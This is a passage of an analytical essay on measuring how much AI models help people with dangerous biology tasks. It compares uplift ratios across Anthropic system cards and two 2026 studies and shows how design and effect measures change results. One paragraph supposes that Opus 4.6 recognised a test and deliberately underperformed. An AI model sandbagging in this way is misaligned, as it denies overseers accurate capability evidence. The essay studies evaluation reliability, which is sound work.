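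These statements suggest that Anthropic became more concerned about its models during 2026. They matter for decisions about safeguards, but they contain no number that can be plotted on the same axis as 1.82 or 1.97.

### One model, several results

The table below gives results for the two tasks that Anthropic used for more than one generation of models. An asterisk marks control scores calculated from the published scores and ratios.

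| Card | Model tested | Participants and time | Score with Claude | Control score | Uplift ratio | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquisition plan** | | | | | | |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 3.7 | Contractors, 12 hours over two days | 50% ± 21% | 24% ± 9% | 2.1 | – |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic employees, 12 hours over two days | 57% ± 20% | 27% ± 9% | 2.1 | – |
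| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7, updated rubric | Earlier round of testing | – | – | 1.53 | – |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 | Contractors, 8–10 per group, up to two days | 42% ± 11% | 25% ± 13% | 1.70 | – |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Contractors, 8–10 per group, up to two days | 63% ± 13% | 25% ± 13% | 2.53 | – |
| **Virus protocol** | | | | | | |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Doctoral-level biologists | 40% | 31%* | 1.32 | 9.57 |
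| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Doctoral-level biologists, two days | 50% | 27%* | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Doctoral-level biologists, four days | 67% | 34%* | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, revised figures | Doctoral-level biologists, four days | 61% | – | – | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Doctoral-level biologists, three days | 52% | – | – | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Doctoral-level biologists | – | – | – | 4.3 |

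Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 each appear in more than one trial, so their ratios can be compared to see how much a result depends on the trial. Sonnet 3.7 has ratios of 2.1, 1.53 and 1.32, and the highest is 1.6 times the lowest. Opus 4 has ratios of 2.53 and 1.82, and the first is 1.4 times the second. Both differences between trials of the same model are much larger than the step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 on the protocol task, which is a factor of 1.08.

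The uplift ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.53, and Anthropic's description suggests that Deloitte got the lower figure by applying the updated rubric to the results of the earlier testing. If so, the change in scoring alone removed about half of the uplift above a ratio of 1.

The further fall to 1.32 need not be an error. People with doctoral training may gain less from a model than contractors without that training, and writing a protocol is a different task from writing an acquisition plan. Even if both numbers are correct, plotting them on one chart would be misleading.

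The headline ratios in the cards published at each model's release are 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which makes the newest model look the least helpful. The Opus 4.5 card gives ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 for the same three models, a steady rise that could suggest a linear trend.

Comparisons within a task are more trustworthy. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks, by a factor of 1.65 for acquisition plans under the updated rubric and 1.38 for protocols. Getting the same direction in two trials with different kinds of participants is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 was the more helpful model, though the size of its advantage differed between them.

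The evidence that the ratio improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is much weaker. Suppose each protocol trial had ten people per group, in line with the sizes Anthropic gives for other trials, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The 95% intervals for the ratio would then be about 1.3 to 2.6 for Opus 4 and 1.5 to 2.6 for Opus 4.5. On the same assumptions, a pair of trials would need about 600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8%.

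Critical failures provide the longest run of results on one task. They fell from 9.57 with Sonnet 3.7 to 8.36 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5, rose to 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and fell again to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The overall decline is large and, unlike the ratio, doesn't depend on dividing by a small, uncertain control score. It is the best evidence in the cards that people using Claude were writing better protocols by 2026.

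But these are raw results for the groups with Claude. Without the control group's count from each round, we can't rule out that a fall in critical failures partly reflects more time or better participants. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, gives an average of 11.6 critical failures for a control group that had only the internet. If this second-hand figure is right, Mythos Preview's users averaged 7.3 fewer than the control group. A control figure from each model's trial would make the results a much better series.

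### Why did people do worse with Opus 4.6?

On the protocol task, people with Opus 4.6 scored lower and made more critical errors than people with Opus 4.5. Most of Anthropic's automated tests would predict the opposite. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 0.524 for Opus 4.5. It also passed Anthropic's lower limits on all six computational biology tasks, while Opus 4.5 had passed them on three. The two models were almost level on the VCT, at 48.3% for Opus 4.6 and 47.7% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse on only one test, one of two long virology tasks, where it scored 0.79 against 0.845. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date.

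Anthropic suggests that the time limits may account for some of the difference. The published scores fit this well. Opus 4 users had two days and scored 0.50, Opus 4.6 users had three days and scored 0.52, and Opus 4.5 users had four days and scored 0.61. Critical failures fell in the same order, from 8.4 to 6.6 to 5.6. Three results would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so this is only suggestive. Still, the scores follow the number of days allowed more regularly than they follow release date.

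Chance could also explain the drop. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, two equally helpful models would differ by at least 9 points about one time in seven. If Opus 4.5's original score of 0.668 is used, the gap is 15 points, which is much less likely to arise by chance, so the unexplained revision affects this comparison too.

Another possibility is weak elicitation, meaning that participants failed to get the best out of the model. Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 than the one it released, though automated tests suggested the two had comparable capabilities. In a separate examination, experts found that Opus 4.6 presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence and invented some citations. A model with these flaws could have more biological knowledge than its predecessor and still lead its users into more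 mistakes, especially if they had less time to check its answers.

Finally, Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was being tested and deliberately done worse. Anthropic investigated this possibility for Opus 4.5, in the sections of that model's card on awareness of evaluations and on deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous capabilities. Opus 4.6's higher scores on most automated tests are evidence that it wasn't trying to appear less capable in general. They don't rule out a narrower effect, since a long conversation about reconstructing a dangerous virus looks more like a safety test than a set of computational biology problems does.

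To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to test both models at the same time, with the same time limit and randomly assigned participants. It could then review the conversations for signs of poor use or deliberate underperformance. The creative biology trial allows a more direct comparison than the protocol trials because Anthropic reports results for both models on that task. It found no statistically significant difference between them.

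## Which differences between studies change what is being measured?

Two uplift studies can disagree because of chance or because they estimate different quantities. If both were rerun with unlimited participants, disagreement caused by chance factors, such as which volunteers signed up, would disappear. Any remaining disagreement would come from differences in what the studies estimate.

Some differences between studies average out in a large collection but bias the result in a small one. For example, a strict grader lowers every score in a trial. If 50 trials each chose a grader at random, the effects of strict and lenient grading would roughly cancel out. Biological uplift research has only a handful of studies, so it is safer to treat most differences in design as changes in what is being measured.

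Published papers often leave out the practical problems behind these differences. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they had approached about these problems. Six of the 16 studies they discussed were about biology, and three of the 16 were not expected to be published. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews are less informative about developers' own trials.

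### The task

Participants in uplift studies answer questions, write plans or do physical work. Models produce text, so a participant can submit a model's answer to a question almost unchanged. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 80% of participants with access to models asked the models for direct answers to key questions. Laboratory work requires a physical result, such as a dish of living cells, which a model can't supply. We should therefore expect the most uplift on questions that models answer well, and less on laboratory work.

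However, difficulty alone doesn't lower the uplift ratio. Suppose 60% of novices find the right method with a model and 20% find it without one, but only a tenth of those who find it in either group have the manual skill to carry it out. The completion rates are 6% and 2%, so the ratio is still 3. The ratio shrinks if the model's advice fails in practice, or if people without a model eventually learn the method from videos and failed attempts.

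Extra time can reduce uplift on one task and increase it on another. The Active Site trial gives some evidence that people without models caught up. Half of the model group had passed the cell culture task by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45, so a trial that stopped after a month might well have found a higher uplift ratio. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models kept improving on several sets of written questions, while the control group's scores hardly changed.

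Statistical adjustment cannot convert uplift on questions into uplift in the laboratory unless a study has measured both. Researchers could estimate a conversion factor by recruiting one pool of people and randomly assigning each person a type of task and whether they can use a model. The factor might not hold for later models, which could be much better at using a camera to guide someone's lab work.

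### The participants and their practice with models

Someone who knows little biology has more to learn from a model but is less able to notice its mistakes. Greater expertise can therefore increase or decrease uplift.

Practice with models should increase uplift. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. In the Active Site data, the models' effect on the odds of passing cell culture was 0.57 times as large for each standard deviation of extra experience with language models, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. This estimate suggests that experience reduces uplift, but it is too imprecise to settle the matter. Participants reported their own experience, and the four hours of training they all received may have narrowed the differences between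 them.

Participants' expectations also matter, because participants know whether they have a model and there is no placebo for one. People who expect the model to help may try harder, and people without one may give up sooner. Both reactions would increase measured uplift, and they could change as public opinion of AI changes.

If two studies recorded the same traits, analysts can adjust for some differences between their participants by giving more weight to some people in one study, so that its mix matches the other's. Hong and colleagues measured biology experience, experience with models and non-verbal reasoning, which makes their trial unusually suitable for this. But reweighting only works for kinds of people who took part in both studies. Reweighting results from paid undergraduates can't show how people determined to cause harm would perform, because no researcher can recruit such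 people.

### The drifting control group

Uplift is the improvement over what the control group can do, so better tools for the control group reduce the measured uplift. Those tools now improve every year even if researchers don't choose to change them, as search engines add AI-written answers.

Suppose that in 2024, 10% of people with ordinary internet search pass a test, compared with 40% of people with the best model. By 2027, AI-written answers in search results have raised the control group's pass rate to 25%, and a better model has raised the other group's to 50%. The uplift ratio has fallen from 4 to 2, and the gap from 30 percentage points to 25, even though people with models do better than before. Compared with the 2024 control group, their ratio would have risen from 4 to 5.

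Both later ratios are correct. The ratio of 2 measures how much the newest model adds to what everyone already has, which helps a developer decide whether to release it. The ratio of 5 measures how far AI as a whole has raised people's abilities since 2024, which is closer to what a government needs to estimate total risk. One practitioner called the danger of confusing them a "boiling frog" problem, because each new model may add only a little to the tools already available while the total rise is large.

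Researchers can slow the drift by keeping AI away from the control group, as Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tried to do. This makes the control group more comparable with older ones, but less like people outside the study each year. It also can't remove AI-written web pages or what participants learned from a model before the study. A trial with two control groups, one using current search and the other using search with AI blocked, would come closer to measuring uplift over both baselines.

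Secret use of AI by the control group has the same effect as better search. A practitioner expected more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but could not see whether participants used models elsewhere. They argue that participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, since most were on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. If researchers know who broke the rules, standard methods can correct for the cheating.

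Correcting for the drift requires control scores on the same task at both dates, and few such scores exist. The practitioners describe the mechanism but do not measure it. Scores in Anthropic's control groups did not rise steadily on its virus protocol task, but the time limits also changed. It is therefore unknown how much drift has already lowered measured uplift.

### Grading

Changing the grading standard can raise or lower measured uplift. In the Active Site trial, assessors judged the same people on the same tasks against both an intermediate milestone and a final pass mark. On the second core task, the uplift ratio was 1.21 for the milestone and 0.85 for the pass mark. On the third, it was 0.99 for the milestone and 1.54 for the pass mark. On both tasks, the choice of standard determines whether the estimate is above or below 1, although all four intervals are wide and chance may account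 for much of the difference.

Graders can bias the results if they know which participants had a model. This is hard to hide in written answers, though easy to hide with laboratory samples. In Zhang and colleagues' free-text responses, people with models wrote about 38 words more on average and used more step-by-step lists. A grader could often guess the group from this style, and would overstate the uplift if the style impressed them. The risk is greater for written plans than for multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key.

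Of the five differences, grading is the easiest to remove, provided that researchers keep the original answers and measurements so they can regrade every study with one rubric. For example, part of the instructions for Zhang and colleagues' long virology exercise was missing, so for that part they scored people on seven criteria and models on ten. Regrading the models' answers on the same seven would make the scores comparable. Researchers can't regrade from published averages alone, and regrading can't make answers to different tasks comparable.

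### Model access

A public model with safeguards should produce less uplift than a research version without them, because it refuses some requests. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the virology exercise without human users, two of them refused most or all of the prompts. Human participants seldom mentioned refusals, perhaps because they could rephrase a request or switch to another model. But the evidence from their comments is rough, because the automated coding also found language model refusals in the responses of 22% of control participants, who had no model.

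Testing a model with its safeguards in place measures what an ordinary user could obtain at the time, while testing it without them measures what the model could contribute if they failed. Counting refusals helps to compare the two, but it doesn't show what a person would have done after being refused. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the two versions.

The public version of a model may also change during a study. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the model group at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result covers more than one version of the model and can't be plotted as a single point on a chart by model.

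### Same generation of models, different uplift

The two studies from 2026 show how much these differences can matter together. The usual headline figure is about 1.4 for the Active Site trial and 4.16 for the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

The two studies tested models from nearly the same period. Zhang and colleagues give no dates for their data collection, but Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through it, in May 2025, and the written questions took two months. The Active Site sessions began on 26 June. Many of the models were the same, but Active Site participants also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks, so their models were slightly newer overall. If progress in AI explained the gap between the results, the Active Site trial should have found more uplift, but it found less.

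Part of the gap comes from the use of different units. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, equivalent to an uplift ratio of about 3.5. The Active Site figure, 1.42, is already an uplift ratio, but it comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after the trial to predict the effect on a typical laboratory task. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. In the same units, the studies differ by a factor of about 2.5. If both intervals are accurate, the true factor could be from about 1.2 to 5. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though Zhang and colleagues' interval may be too narrow because so few people answered the written questions.

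Most of the design differences favour a higher ratio in the Scale AI and SecureBio study:

| Difference | Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI and SecureBio) | Study whose uplift it should raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Physical work | Questions and coding problems, many of which models can solve alone | Scale AI and SecureBio |
| Time | Up to 156 hours, with unlimited attempts | At most 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Probably Scale AI and SecureBio, since the control group had less time to catch up |
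| Participants | Mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields | Mostly arts and social science backgrounds for the written questions; some participants had experience in testing models | Probably Scale AI and SecureBio |
| Control group | AI blocked by firewalls | AI forbidden, with less enforcement | Active Site, if anyone cheated |
| Scoring | More than half of the control group passed two of the five tasks | Low control scores on most question sets | Scale AI and SecureBio |
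| Model access | Safety classifiers off | Safeguards on | Active Site |

Pass/fail scoring limits the uplift ratio, because a group's pass rate cannot exceed 100%. In the Active Site trial, 78% of the control group passed the preparatory task and 55% passed cell culture. Even if everyone with a model had passed, the ratios would have been about 1.3 and 1.8, so neither task could have produced a ratio of 3.5.

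The task probably has the largest influence. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants with scientific or technical backgrounds had an uplift ratio of 4.7 on one coding problem and 0.92 on the long virology exercise. These ratios differ by a factor of five, even though the researchers, the kind of participants and the selection of models were the same. Each task had only about 15 participants, so the factor is uncertain, but it shows that a difference in tasks alone could produce a 2.5-fold gap between two studies.

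The same caution applies to studies from different dates. Suppose a study of a 2024 model finds a ratio of 1.5 and a differently designed study of a 2026 model finds 3. If design can shift the result by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, the true change in uplift could be anything from a slight fall (a factor of 0.8) to a fivefold rise. Design differences can also hide progress, since a better model tested on a harder task may appear to help less. One pair of studies can't establish how large the design effect usually is, but an analyst who reads the doubling as progress is assuming that the effect is small.

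### Remedies from the practitioners

Paskov and colleagues draw nine challenges from the interviews and mark the main kinds of validity each one threatens. Internal validity means that the comparison between groups is fair. Construct validity means that the study measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity means that the result carries over to other people, settings and dates. Five of the nine challenges threaten external validity, a problem that matters much more for a trend than for a study of one model at one moment.

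The practitioners also proposed remedies. Those most useful for a trend have to be in place before a study begins:

- **Shared tasks.** Several organisations would contribute to a common library, so that later studies could repeat earlier tasks.
- **Standard control groups.** Researchers would agree on a set of permitted tools for each setting and state what the model is being compared with.
- **Fixed model versions.** Developers would guarantee researchers access to an unchanged version for the length of a study. If they kept it available for longer, researchers could also test an old model beside a new one, with participants who had the same practice and the same search engines.
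- **Measured skill with AI.** Researchers would record how experienced participants are with models and balance the groups accordingly.

To limit cheating, practitioners suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the rules. They also suggested piloting a study on AI agents to find badly designed tasks. This could save money, but agents can't show how a nervous beginner handles equipment.

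Other proposals are less suitable for biology. A company that releases a product in stages creates a natural experiment, because some customers get it before others for reasons unrelated to their ability. That could work well for measuring office productivity, but it would reveal little about dangerous biological skills because ordinary customers have no reason to demonstrate them.

Correcting results afterwards requires knowing what the researchers did, and a practitioner complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Security is a legitimate reason to withhold the details of a task, but a much weaker one for withholding the time limit, the number of participants or the control group's score. Practitioners suggested sharing the sensitive details in fuller reports for a restricted group of readers.

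### When varied designs help

A good argument against making every study alike is that if all researchers used the same 60 virology questions, rising uplift might show only that models had become better at those questions. Varied designs test whether an effect generalises. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on evidence from several studies with complementary designs.

Combining studies works when they address a common claim and have different weaknesses. One example is the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices at least some help. People with models did better on four of the five laboratory tasks in one study and seven of the eight question sets in the other. The laboratory evidence is weak by itself, but the agreement makes it less likely that models help only with written questions. The size of the benefit remains unclear because the two studies' results disagree about it.

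Varied study designs help in estimating a trend only if the mix of designs stays roughly the same over time. Differences between studies would then scatter the points around the trend line without changing its slope. But the mix has changed from written plans and answers in the one-off studies of 2024 to laboratory work and benchmark questions in the later ones.

Even with a stable mix of study designs, the scatter in results would make a trend hard to detect. If the two 2026 studies are typical, design differences spread uplift ratios by a factor of about 1.8 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Researchers would then need about 11 studies from each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of uplift, even if every study had unlimited participants. The factor of 1.8 is a crude estimate from one pair of studies, but if the spread were half as large on the logarithmic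 scale, researchers would still need about three studies per period.

A more efficient approach would be to repeat the same few designs at each date, such as one set of questions and one laboratory trial, and measure how uplift changes within each. If uplift rose in both, it would be hard to attribute the rise to either design.

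## Can one effect measure put the results on a common scale?

Studies with different designs might still be comparable if researchers expressed their results in the same unit. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the uplift ratio, U = HAI / H, which divides the score of a human with AI by the score of a human alone. The original units cancel, and they argue that the ratio therefore allows "meaningful comparisons across diverse tasks, domains, and studies", whether the scores were percentages of correct answers, items processed per minute or marks on a subjective scale.

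They also reviewed the published studies and gave a ratio for each one that had figures. These are the rows that concern biology:

| Study | Task | What graders scored | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | Attack plans | Viability | 0.94 (not significant) |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Research questions on biological threats | Accuracy, completeness, innovation, time, difficulty | 1.15 (not significant) |
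| Meta, Llama 3 | Plans for a chemical or biological attack | Accuracy, detail, detection, success | No figure (not significant) |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 3.7 | Acquisition plans | Task score | 2.1 (significant) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plans | Task score | Opus 4: 2.5 (significant); Sonnet 4: 1.7 and Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Virus protocol | Task score | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |
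| Anthropic, safeguards report of May 2025 | Acquiring a virus | Task score | No figure (not significant) |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Accuracy | No figure (not significant) |

Some entries in the last column combine several results into one number, so the column is less of a common scale than it looks. The table gives a single 0.94 for RAND's two models, although one model's result was above the control group's and the other's was below it. OpenAI's 1.15 covers two kinds of participants and five outcomes. Two of those outcomes, time and difficulty, are better when they are lower, so a helpful model would push their ratios below 1. The table gives no method for combining these results.

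### Four ways to express the same result

The ratio has three common alternatives. In the formulas below, p₁ and p₀ are the success rates of people with a model and of the control group, M₁ and M₀ are the same groups' average scores, and s is the standard deviation of individual scores. The example is the earlier gardening study, in which beginners with a model answered 12 of 20 questions correctly and the control group answered 8.

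| Measure | Formula | Gardening study | Value if the model makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 60% / 40% = 1.5 | 1 |
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points | 0 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 | 1 |
| Standardised mean difference | (M₁ − M₀) / s | (12 − 8) / 4 = 1 | 0 |

All four numbers are correct, and the first three are easy to convert between if a study gives both groups' success rates. In the main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, and the difference is −1.4 percentage points. The odds of success were 4 to 73 with models and 5 to 71 without, so the odds ratio is 0.78.

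The ratio and the odds ratio are almost equal here because success was rare. On the cell culture task, which more than half of each group passed, the ratio is 1.25 but the odds ratio is 1.79. Someone who read the odds ratio as an uplift ratio would think that models had raised the pass rate by 79% instead of 25%.

The uplift ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. For cell culture, people with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed as people without them, and people without models were 1.43 times as likely to fail. The second ratio looks like a larger effect, although both describe the same people. Multiplying the two gives the odds ratio of 1.79. The odds ratio and the difference keep the same size whichever outcome the researcher counts.

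The same problem arises with critical failures on Anthropic's virus protocol task. People with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. They had 35% fewer failures but avoided only 20% more (13.7 compared with 11.4).

### The ceiling on the ratio

As with the Active Site pass rates, the ratio for any score capped at 100% cannot exceed 100% divided by the control group's score. The ratio can reach 20 when the control group scores 5%, but only 4 when it scores 25% and 2 when it scores 50%.

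This is why the upper safety limit in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, a ratio of 5, looked impossible to reach. Ho and Berg point out that the control group scored 25%, so people with Claude would have needed to score 125%. They allow that the scale might go above 100%, since the system card doesn't give its range.

The card also states the limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guess that it means the gain divided by the score with Claude. A ratio of 5 always gives 0.8 on that formula, so the two limits would be the same and equally out of reach. Ho and Berg would find it more natural to subtract one score from the other, but adding 80 points to the 25% scored without Claude gives 105%, which is also impossible. Perhaps 0.8 was the average score of the group with Claude, since Anthropic had used an average of 80% as a limit for Sonnet 3.7, and the Opus 4 card calls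 the scores in its chart "raw scores". If so, participants could have reached the limit, but at a ratio of 3.2 rather than 5.

Anthropic says the figure of 5 came from its analysis of the threat. A fivefold increase is possible for a real attack, because the chance of success without a model may be very low and could rise, for example, from 1% to 5%. Anthropic then adopted similar limits for the written trial and called this conservative, since a written plan leaves out most of the practical obstacles and a given ratio on paper should mean less than the same ratio in reality. But the control group in the trial already scored 25%, and five times that is more than 100%, so the upper limit was less cautious there. The lower limit of 2.8 did not have this problem, because it required a score of only 70%, and it was the limit that influenced the decision on Opus 4.

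Vaccaro and colleagues also use a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. They recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. For a pass/fail task, this means about 80 people per group if 5% of the control group would pass, and about 470 if 1% would. The number of people needed to detect the same ratio therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the task.

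### Zeros and arbitrary scales

At the other extreme, the ratio can be infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning. In a small study, an infinite ratio may only mean that the control group was unlucky. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes 60% of the time.

In the Los Alamos study, three of five people succeeded on the first attempt with o1, and one of five did without it. If that one person had failed, the ratio of success rates would have been infinite instead of 3. Statisticians often avoid a zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each group, which would give a ratio of 7. Adding a tenth of each instead would give 31. Neither figure is much evidence about o1, because both depend largely on the size of the correction.

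The ratio is undefined when both groups score zero, as they did on one of the coding tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The difference is more useful when a group scores zero. It is 60 percentage points if three of five succeed in one group and none of five in the other, and zero if everyone fails.

A ratio is also meaningful only on a scale where zero means "none". Suppose graders rate plans from 1 to 10, and the average is 5 in the control group and 6 in the group with a model. The ratio is 6/5, or 1.20. If the graders relabel the scale to run from 0 to 9, the averages become 4 and 5, and the ratio rises to 1.25 even though no participant did any better.

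Rubrics have a less obvious version of the same problem. If 10 of the 100 marks in the Opus 4 trial had been for things that every participant got right, such as putting the plan in a sensible order, removing those marks would have changed the scores from 63 and 25 to 53 and 15, and raised the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5. Anthropic's lower safety limit is 2.8, so including or leaving out a few easy marks could have moved the model across it.

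This objection doesn't apply to pass rates or items processed per minute, where zero has a clear meaning. The ratio works for counts and rates like these, but not for subjective ratings or rubric scores, which have no natural zero. The claim that it works for any kind of score is therefore too broad.

Anthropic's earlier protocol trials showed that the ratio is sensitive to the control score, and this matters most when the control group is small. Anthropic compared 12 people using Mythos Preview with a control group of six. Suppose those six averaged 30% and individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Chance could easily have put the control average anywhere from about 20% to 40%. If people with the model averaged 60%, the ratio would be 3 with a control average of 20% and 1.5 with a control average of 40%.

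### The alternatives have their own problems

The difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to convert into numbers of people. If 1,000 novices attempt a task and a model raises the success rate by 4 points, about 40 more of them will succeed. But a rise from 50% to 54% and a rise from 1% to 5% are both 4 points. For a dangerous skill that hardly anyone has, most analysts would want to know that the rise from 1% to 5% means five times as many people have it. Differences between rubric scores are also hard to compare, because a point on one rubric may be much easier to earn than a point on another.

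The odds ratio avoids the ceiling because the odds can rise indefinitely as the success rate approaches 100%. With a control score of 25%, an odds ratio of 5 requires a score of 62.5% in the group with a model, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. If Anthropic had defined its upper limit as an odds ratio and treated each rubric mark as a pass or fail, Opus 4 would have exceeded the limit with an odds ratio of 5.1. Under the definition Anthropic used, the same scores were about halfway to the limit.

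The odds ratio for a whole test can be lower than the odds ratio for every group of questions in it. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that with a model, novices improve from 50% to 80% on the easy questions and from 5% to 17.4% on the hard ones. The odds ratio is 4 for each half, but on the whole test novices improve from 27.5% to 48.7%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.5. From the same answers, an analyst who adjusts for the difficulty of each question will report about 4, while one who uses the overall scores will report 2.5. The odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is therefore harder to compare with others, because they adjusted their figures "for variability".

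The standardised mean difference suits ratings and rubrics better, since it doesn't change if a scale starts at 0 instead of 1. But it depends on how much the participants differ. If the gardening researcher recruited beginners with very similar knowledge, the standard deviation might fall from 4 questions to 2. The same gain of 4 questions would then count as 2 standard deviations instead of 1, even though the model helped each person just as much.

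Few developers publish the figures needed to calculate a standardised difference. People using Opus 4 scored 38 points more than the control group, and both averages were reported with "± 13%". If that figure is the standard deviation, the standardised difference is 2.9. If it is the standard error and each group had nine people, the standard deviation is 39 points and the standardised difference is 1.0.

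Results may also vary more in one group than in the other. In the earlier Sonnet 3.7 trial, the contractors' results were 24% ± 9% without Claude and 50% ± 21% with it. If these are standard deviations, two common methods give different effect sizes. Dividing the 26-point gain by the control group's standard deviation gives 2.9, the same as for Opus 4. Dividing it by the pooled standard deviation of both groups gives 1.6, little more than half the Opus 4 result.

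Meta-analysts can also put pass/fail results on this scale by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. The conversion assumes that each pass or fail reflects an underlying skill that varies smoothly between people. It gives 0.32 for the Active Site cell culture task and 0.79 for the overall result from Zhang and colleagues. A figure of 2.9 for Opus 4 would be far larger than both. This could be partly because a long rubric averages out luck on individual items, which brings people's total scores closer together and makes any gain larger in standard deviations.

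### The choice of measure can reverse a ranking

These problems matter more because the measures don't all put the results in the same order, as two of Anthropic's trials show. Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.53 on the acquisition task (63% against 25%), while Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 1.97 on the virus protocol task (67% against about 34%, in the figures first published).

People with the newer model, Opus 4.5, scored slightly higher than people with the older one, but their ratio was much lower. The difference in ratios is due entirely to the older model's control group scoring lower. If the Opus 4.5 control group had also scored 25%, its ratio would have been about 2.7. Both models closed about half the gap between their control group's score and 100%, so they are level on that measure.

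Both ratios may be right, since the tasks and participants differed. But if charted by release date, the ratios would decline while the scores with Claude would rise slightly.

A reversal can occur without differences in design. The first two results below come from the Active Site trial, and the last three come from a single study, with the same selection of models.

| Result | With models | Control group | Uplift ratio | Difference (percentage points) | Odds ratio |
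|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −1.4 | 0.78 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | +14 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, VCT | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 | +23 | 7.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 | +31 | 6.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best coding task | 77.8% | 16.7% | 4.7 | +61 | 17.5 |

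The VCT has the highest ratio of the five. The coding task has by far the largest difference and odds ratio. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has a lower ratio and odds ratio than the VCT but a larger difference.

Suppose the VCT result belonged to a model from 2025 and the Human Pathogen result to one from 2026. Uplift would appear to fall by about a quarter if measured as a ratio but rise by more than a third if measured as a difference, so the direction of the trend would depend on the analyst's choice of measure. Small samples also make the ratio unstable. The coding scores are consistent with 7 of 9 people passing with models and 1 of 6 without, which would account for the 15 people who did the task. If those were the counts, one more success in the control group would have halved the ratio to 2.3.

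Anyone who does fit a trend to ratios should use their logarithms. A doubling in one study and a halving in another should average to no effect, but the mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The mean of their logarithms is 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

### A common unit is not a common estimand

Converting results to one measure is still worthwhile because it removes disagreements that exist only because of the units, such as part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 in the two 2026 studies. It also helps within a series that keeps the same task, participants and control conditions, where any of the four measures would usually show whether there was a large improvement. No single measure is best for every purpose, so developers can help most by publishing both groups' scores. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that system cards include these, along with the model's score on its own and confidence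 intervals. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they needed.

But a unit only describes how large a change was, not what changed or for whom. If a teacher doubles one pupil's typing speed and the number of chess games another pupil wins, both results are ratios of 2, but their average doesn't measure improvement in either typing or chess. Similarly, the ratios of 5.4 on the VCT and 1.25 for cell culture have the same unit, but the first is for choosing correct statements on a screen and the second is for keeping cells alive. Both are reasonable estimates, but they estimate different quantities, and no choice of effect measure can convert one into the other.

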